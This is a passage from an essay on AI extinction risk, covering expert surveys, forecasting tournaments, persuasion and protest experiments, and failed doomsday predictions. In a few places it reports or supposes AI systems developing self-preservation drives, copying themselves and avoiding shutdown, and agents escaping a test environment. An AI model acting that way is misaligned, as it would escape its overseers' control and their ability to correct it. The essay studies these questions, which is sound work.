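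The 3% is a share of respondents and the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and is certain that it will flood elections with fake videos, may well name the fake videos. Respondents could give only one answer, and their answers varied so much that even the most common worry got only 11%. They also had to think of extinction themselves, as voters have to think of AI in open-ended polls. The 3% are the researchers who named existential risk as their top concern, a detail the headline leaves out. We can't tell from this result how many others would rank it second, or how likely researchers think it is.

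Researchers in the two surveys worry most about the same risks. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%.

The London survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts notes that 4% of the people contacted responded, that the survey's authors chose whom to contact in a way outsiders can't check, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Grace is defending her own rival survey, but its 15% response rate is not a good reason to dismiss it and rely on one with a 4% rate.

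### Two views of what AI is

None of these surveys explains why experts disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their level of concern. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

In Field's survey, experts' answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it. The clusters are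 loose, and many people held views from both. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated.

Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas of AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that resources and survival help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says only 21% "had heard of" it, and Intelligibberish repeats this, but that figure excludes people who had heard of it but knew it less well.) Of those who knew the idea, 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

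Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Or a third factor could produce both. Safety researchers know the terms because of their job, and most chose the job because they were worried, so even the ten or so in the sample could account for much of the correlation.

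Some respondents agreed with an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, but only 21% were familiar with the term for that argument. The safety researchers, for their part, were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than other respondents.

A small experiment in the same survey tested whether reading about the danger changes minds. Field randomly gave each person one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people finished that part, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The AI Impacts results are harder to reconcile with Field's explanation that unfamiliarity causes doubt.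 If it did, people who had hardly thought about the subject should have given lower odds of extinction than everyone else, but their median was the same.

Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies that this automation would set off explosive growth. Company staff may know more about what the newest systems can do, but they may also tend to overrate the technology their careers depend on.

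People who work on existential risk are more worried than either group. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate, since few people who think the risk is negligible would choose to work on it.

### What happened when the two sides argued it out

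From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to get experts to persuade each other. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. The institute offered prizes for both persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts.

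By the end of the exercise, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Individual estimates of extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the most extreme answers at either end.

Neither the superforecasters nor the experts are obvious authorities. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting events decades away. The experts knew more about AI, but many had ties to effective altruism, while few superforecasters did.

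In 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group to find out why the gap was so wide. For eight weeks, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for the specific points that explained their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 150 times higher.

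This is better evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity than Field's five-minute reading. The sceptics spent weeks going over the arguments with people who believed them, and remained sceptical. The concerned participants also mostly kept their view, lowering their estimate by only a fifth after hearing the sceptics' best objections.

The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap between them. The same people might answer differently today, because the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 did something partly similar.

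The concerned and sceptical participants disagreed much less about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader range of bad outcomes from AI, the median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, since the sceptics expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive and thought society would have time to adapt. They also started from the view that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong evidence, while the concerned participants thought that building something smarter than people was alarming enough in itself.

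So far, the evidence on the speed of AI progress has supported the concerned side. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public, and scores the forecasts as events unfold. In 2026 it concluded that these experts were underestimating AI progress. That weakens the position of any sceptic whose main argument is that dangerous AI is a long way off, but is less of a challenge to someone who expects rapid progress and thinks people will stay in control. Bloomberg cited the panel in September 2026 when it asked whether AI will kill us all, and answered that it probably won't but that the odds are worryingly high, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

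Some of the panel's results are easy to misread because members are sometimes asked to forecast what fellow members will later say about an event, rather than the event itself. For example, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress had best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

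### Where the arguments part

A study of public interviews found much the same source of disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models sorted each speaker's premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the output for a sample of thirty speakers.

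On extinction, optimists and pessimists mostly differed over forecasts and causes. They rarely disagreed about current facts, and they shared the relevant values, since nobody argued that extinction would be acceptable. When the models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, 82% of the pairs on extinction contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Someone can consistently believe that AI will destroy many jobs and create better ones, but not that humanity will both survive and go extinct. The podcast guests were not a random sample of experts, and what they said in interviews may differ from what originally convinced them.

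One pair was Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the risk is close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put it at 99%. LeCun argues that people will develop AI gradually and fix problems as they appear, as they have with earlier technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that humanity might not survive one failure.

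In principle, evidence can settle disputes about forecasts and causes, unlike disputes about values. But LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether people would survive a serious failure and learn from it. If Yampolskiy is right that they wouldn't, the evidence for his view would come too late to help anyone.

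## Experiments on persuasion and protest

People who are new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction often become more worried when they hear it. Researchers have recorded this change within minutes of a talk or a reading, but have barely begun to test whether it lasts or leads anyone to act. The best experiments on protest are about the climate and animal rights movements. In them, disruptive tactics make people dislike the protesters, often without turning them against the cause.

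### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) compared people's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

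Attendees answered the same anonymous poll twice. The main question was almost identical to the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or disempowerment, but it added the assumption that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the poll both times.

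Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the argument.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
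| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and they were already worried. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with it. The talk might have had a different effect on people who would not have chosen to attend.

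Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another topic. Some people will change their answer when asked the same question twice, but chance alone would have lowered about as many estimates as it raised, so something about the evening raised them. The cause may have been the arguments or social pressure, since everyone knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Making the poll anonymous reduced that pressure but did not remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

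Both authors were on stage, and Soares had written the book, yet they reported that no self-described expert became more worried. Two of the ten experts became less worried, too few to show a trend. The simplest explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Months of organised debate between specialists and sceptical forecasters had also changed few minds.

Newcomers may be harder to persuade than these results suggest, because Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had known beforehand only after the event. Someone whose opinion had just changed might feel that they had known very little. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but an audience swayed by a good speaker would feel more confident too.

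### What AI researchers say in reply

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. These interviews are the fullest record of how experts respond in conversation. Field later used a language model to pick out the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and based nine survey statements on the most common ones.

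Some interviewees thought that human-level AI was too far away to worry about, or that existing methods would never produce it. Others expected AI to remain a tool with no goals of its own, or thought people could simply switch it off. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, and only 17% agreed that safety research often slows progress and wastes time.

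The objection that advanced AI is far off gets weaker as the technology improves, and researchers' forecasts have become much shorter since Gates's interviews. The objection that people could switch AI off concerns what a very capable system would do, so someone could still hold it even if such a system seemed near.

Gates also noticed that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical arguments. Some of Field's respondents had similar preferences. One complained that an assigned passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. Respondents rated a passage by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, as the most convincing, above an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Neither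 passage measurably changed their beliefs. Russell's reputation may explain the higher rating, but so may the different arguments in the two passages. Testing the effect of reputation would require putting different names on the same text.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,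 how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Reading headlines about human extinction from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, this is stronger evidence that warnings can change beliefs than the Harvard study provides. The effect was small, and participants read very little.

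Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. The drop disappeared in their third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

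People can evidently worry about present and long-term risks from AI at the same time. Institutions could still be distracted, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited hours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where she works, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of attention to present ones.

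### Which messages move people

Longer readings seem to have a clearer effect than headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence on loss of control, the question closest to extinction, was inconclusive.

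The result on society is the more trustworthy of the two, because participants answered the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time, which could explain some of the change. They also measured the change only against readers' earlier answers, not against another group.

The main experiment, with 718 other participants, compared people who read passages describing AI in human terms, such as how models "think", with people who read the same material in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. This result gives little support to critics who blame public fear on human-like descriptions of AI, though it covers only a single reading.

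*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction, even when true, fail to mobilise people for three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. And people respond best to things they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. As evidence, the paper cites Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low apart from a peak around the 2023 statement. Searches about AI and suicide rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's death, and so did searches for "AI regulation".

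They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall, though adults under 25 ranked that theme fourth.

This method shows only how messages compare with each other. One theme would have come last whether all six led people to lobby their representatives or none did. Each theme was also judged on only three messages, so one odd message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Focus groups also pointed to problems with the winning theme. People worried about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

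The weakest part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is the claim that reminders of death make people defensive, so that they reject the warning. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. If it were true, Hoes and Gilardi's readers should have become less concerned about catastrophe, but they became more concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues' claim about attention has also become less convincing, because the subject was in the news for weeks when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Their argument about political priorities is more convincing, since voters still ranked the economy far above AI that autumn.

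Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction themselves. They hope public anger over everyday harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners did something similar by linking traffic pollution to long-term warming. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the strategy could easily stall if politicians respond only with age limits for chatbots.

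To settle the question, researchers would need to assign messages at random and count what people do. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on Manifund, is a funding proposal for such a test from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest. The lab planned to show about 1,600 people messages about different harms and measure actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. It wrote that virtually no such research existed. Hoes and Gilardi had measured petition signing, but the main text of their article gives no results for it.

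Campaigners are spending money without this information. ControlAI's paid video got 1.6 million views, but a view may last only a few seconds, and the viewer may already agree with the message or soon forget it. ControlAI could learn more by recruiting a few thousand people, showing the video to a random half, and questioning everyone a month later.

### Disliking protesters and rejecting their cause

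Protest gets attention without paid advertising, but it may put people off. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's most radical members do to its moderates. Radicals could make moderates look reasonable by contrast or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group with randomly assigned goals and tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Some participants read that its members marched peacefully. Others read that they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the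 same description of a second, moderate group.

People who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate animal rights group more, and a second experiment, on climate groups, had the same result. Both gains were about a seventh of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about the radicals would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time. Support for the radical animal rights group fell about four times as much as support for the moderate one rose.

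Radical goals alone did not significantly raise support for the moderates, even though a group that wanted to end all meat-eating was much less popular. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups one straight after the other, which made participants more likely to contrast them.

Some evidence of the effect comes from outside the laboratory. The climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022, and researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with the moderate group. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not rule out other causes.

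Other experiments have tested how protest affects the cause itself. In The Conversation's *Just Stop Oil*, a researcher reports that making people like protesters less did not reduce support for their demands. This held for nonviolent protests about racial justice, abortion rights and climate change, and among British, American and Polish participants. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported them less. In the second, reading about the extreme protest still made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

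Most of these studies use invented protests, but Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* uses real news coverage. The research team collected every mainstream British article on disruptive environmental protests over two years, drew 100 at random, favoring widely read ones, and tested them on a fairly representative sample of adults. The preliminary effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mostly positive.

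Animal rights protests have had worse results. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests could worsen attitudes to animals themselves and reduce support for changing how society treats them. People's opinions of activists can therefore affect their opinions of the cause, though later work by the same group suggested that the backlash fades.

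### What might apply to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested radical flank effects with AI groups, so any lesson for them is a guess based on other movements. Opinion on slowing AI looks more like opinion on climate change than opinion on eating meat, since large majorities of Americans already want AI developed more cautiously. A blockade outside OpenAI's offices may therefore make people dislike the protesters without making them want faster AI. The claim that AI will probably kill everyone has far less support, and could lose more of it if people associate the claim with activists they dislike.

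In Simpson and colleagues' experiment, radical tactics such as blocking roads and bloodying trucks made the other group look reasonable, but radical goals did not. This counts against the hope that demanding a permanent ban will make a six-month pause seem moderate. It would still be reckless to conclude that AI campaigners should become more disruptive. The gain to moderates was small, and the studies in which protesters' demands kept their support covered nonviolent protest. Reading that members of an invented group advocate violence is also very different from learning that someone has thrown a Molotov cocktail at a real person's home.

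A contrast also depends on people knowing that there are two groups. After the motorway protests, over 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. The London march against AI in February 2026 drew only about 300 people. Someone who has never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI can't compare their methods and may think of both as "doomers". Opponents can encourage this by linking moderates to radicals, a tactic that Simpson and colleagues warn could cancel any benefit.

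## The comparison with failed predictions of doom

Every past prediction of the imminent end of the world has failed, and critics of the extinction-risk movement often cite this as their reason for ignoring the warning about AI. The failures are a good reason to start out sceptical. How sceptical depends on which past predictions resemble the AI warning, and critics and advocates choose very different ones.

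### The argument from track record

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Within days, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old technology scares, replied with *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). The article compared him to Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who forecast mass starvation in 1968, and described both men as fatalists with too much of their reputation at stake to change their minds. It also quoted Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before you accept that your reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

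In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the center's James Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics that includes overpopulation and peak oil. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Lewis also counts a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as wrong, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But that figure includes only officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years, which is much closer to the forecast.

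Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version of the argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He accepts that people should judge each prediction on its merits, but thinks the public likes such stories enough to make even weak ones popular. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, such as covering the whole Earth in radioactive cobalt. Some then publish a vivid scenario set a decade or two ahead, using looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is nearly always to assume that something possible in principle will happen soon.

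His history also includes fewer failed predictions of doom than critics tend to assume. At a conference in December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world, but Landau-Taylor found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse when those inventions arrived. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel drove passengers mad, which is a much smaller fear than human extinction. The fear that technology would destroy civilisation took hold only after the First World War.

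In 2010, a rationalist made a blunter version of this argument to fellow rationalists. Rationalists often recommend estimating how likely something is from a reference class, the set of past cases it resembles. This one argued that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge class with a success rate of zero, so rationalists should give superhuman AI very low odds too.

### Ehrlich's famines

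Ehrlich's prediction is the critics' favourite example, partly because he gave dates and numbers. He wrote that vast famines would come "sometime between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he instead predicted the famines for the 1970s. The book sold 3 million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times, according to Stanford Magazine.

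Famines did strike Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other countries in the 1970s, but they killed far fewer than the hundreds of millions of people Ehrlich predicted. Large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, even though the world's population had more than doubled, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). The 1960s figure is unusually high because it includes part of the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, but Ehrlich's prediction was wrong whichever decades are compared.

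Ehrlich, who died on 13 March 2026 (Kovarik, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, 2026), argued that he had issued the warnings to prevent the disaster, according to the campaign group Population Connection. That defence doesn't fit what he wrote. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the book's prologue, which said that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He was wrong about this, because high-yield crops did a great deal to prevent famine. In 2009 he said that the book's most serious flaw was perhaps that it was "much too optimistic", according to Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't*.

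His mistake also did harm. Pessimists Archive blames ideas like his for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), a more respectful account, also says that the book influenced oppressive policies. Someone who asks the world to act on a warning "just in case" should therefore consider the harm the action would do if the warning is false.

Critics also cite a bet that Ehrlich lost. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon let him choose any raw materials whose prices he expected to rise. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total, adjusted for inflation, was above $1,000 in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was below, Ehrlich's side would pay. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich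 posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Luck played a large part in Ehrlich's losing his bet on metal prices. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) followed the prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that he would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. Metal prices are also a poor test of whether people will starve.

The second bet Ehrlich offered is more instructive. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider predicted that 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature, carbon dioxide levels and farmland per person. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on human welfare, and said their offer was like betting on the condition of a running track instead of how fast the athletes would run. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, but hunger and poverty kept falling.

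Ehrlich was much better at predicting trends than at predicting how they would affect people. So was the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who told Parliament in 1932 that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy whole cities, but as Landau-Taylor points out, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies had fought with pikes and muskets. Advocates could likewise be right about how capable AI will become and wrong that it will kill everyone, so fast progress in AI doesn't prove the movement right.

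### Y2K and the ozone layer

In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Some people expected power cuts, bank failures and accidental missile launches. Companies and governments spent billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

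It is still hard to say how much harm the repairs prevented. Some countries and many small businesses did little to prepare yet had few serious problems, which suggests that a smaller effort might have been enough. But they often used software that its makers had already fixed, or relied less on computers. Engineers could show that the bug was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the computer fail.

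The ozone layer is a clearer case. Scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, were destroying it, and governments agreed to phase them out. Writers on both sides of the AI debate cite the result. Landau-Taylor lists ozone depletion among the problems industrial society solved. *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering common objections to AI risk, counts the scientists' warning as an accurate one that people acted on in time. Both descriptions are true, so counting the disasters that never happened doesn't show which warnings were false and which were useful.

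Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked, so the claim needs checking. For Y2K and ozone, people can point to the fix and explain how it removed the danger. AI safety has no comparable fix yet. Programmers in the 1990s knew how to fix a two-digit date, whereas Evan Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. If the world survives increasingly capable AI, it may be very hard to tell whether safety research was the reason.

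### Dates taken from scripture

William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. Most entries on lists of failed doomsdays are predictions like these, which offer no physical mechanism that a sceptic could examine.

Miller's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust dates calculated from the Book of Daniel, but it is much weaker evidence about whether engineers can control a machine smarter than they are. It does show that sincere, intelligent people can talk each other into expecting the end of the world, and AI researchers could do the same. Landau-Taylor finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar, but he leaves religious movements off his list because they expected a divinely created utopia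 rather than destruction by technology.

### What a run of failures is worth

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate, based on the track record, of the chance that the next prediction of doom will come true. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 50 failed predictions of doom, the next one has a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2%. The rule assumes that the cases are alike in the ways that matter, and that you started with no idea how often such predictions come true.

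The 1 in 52 chance is only a starting point. Suppose leading experts raise the alarm about half of all real dangers and one in twenty imaginary ones. Their alarm is then ten times as likely if the danger is real, which raises the odds from 1:51 to 10:51, a probability of about 16%. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of past failures and the strength of the evidence.

| Past failures, with no successes | Starting chance | With evidence 10 times likelier if the claim is true | With evidence 100 times likelier |
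|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 16% | 66% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

The first row is the number of popular technological apocalypses before AI on Landau-Taylor's own list, counting nuclear blast, fallout and nuclear winter separately. Including religious prophecies would bring the number into the hundreds. Counting ten times as many failures cancels out evidence that is about ten times stronger, so people who agree about the evidence can still reach very different conclusions because they counted different failed predictions.

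The rule never gives a chance of zero, however many failures go into it. Even 2% is about five times the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, which was 0.38%. Lewis writes that the warnings about AI are simply not true, but a track record of failed predictions can't establish that. Believers can't multiply the odds by ten for every new argument they hear, because ten arguments that depend on the same assumption are worth little more than one.

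### Choosing the cases

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach described the underlying difficulty in 1949: a single event belongs to many classes, and each class gives a different probability. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes the passage.

*Memetic Judo #1* demonstrates this, perhaps unintentionally. It sets aside religious prophecies and considers only warnings that many relevant experts supported. It finds four: overpopulation, which was false, and ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear war, which it counts as real dangers that people at least partly averted. Laplace's rule, which gave 2% for a different list, now gives the next expert-backed warning a 4 in 6 chance (67%) of being real, because three of the four earlier ones were.

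The 67% is no more reliable than the 2%. Will Petillo, who wrote that part of the guide, says he was working from memory. Few scientists expected ozone loss or climate change to kill everyone, so they only loosely count as threats to human existence. Petillo also chose the cases by expert support, so using the worries of Geoffrey Hinton and other experts to raise the figure further would count the same evidence twice.

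A close match to the warnings about AI would be a case where many leading experts on a technology warned that it could wipe out humanity. Nuclear war may be the only one, and it could still happen. In the scare over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, the experts were reassuring. A man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop it from creating a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists had examined the idea and found no danger. AI researchers have no similar consensus that AI is safe.

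Forecasting from past cases works well for some questions. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Shoppers can forecast from many past Christmases, all much like the next one, but there are no past superintelligences to forecast from. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose comparable events, he would choose the origin of life and the emergence of human design, which would suggest that AI will change everything. But he thinks anyone can win an argument by choosing comparisons that suit them, and he prefers to reason about causes and effects.

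Reasoning about causes can also go wrong, as Ehrlich's did. James Franklin and Scott Sisson, in a 2007 report on extreme risks quoted in *How Do and How Should Human Beings Use Reference Classes (Relative Frequencies)?* (2007), recommend using statistical methods to correct the known weaknesses of intuition, but still relying on intuition for the final judgement. They think human judgement is clearly better than formal methods at choosing a reference class. For AI, the track record is most useful as a check on people who are nearly certain of doom. Raising a probability from 2% to 95% requires evidence that is about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

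### Disasters that leave no witnesses

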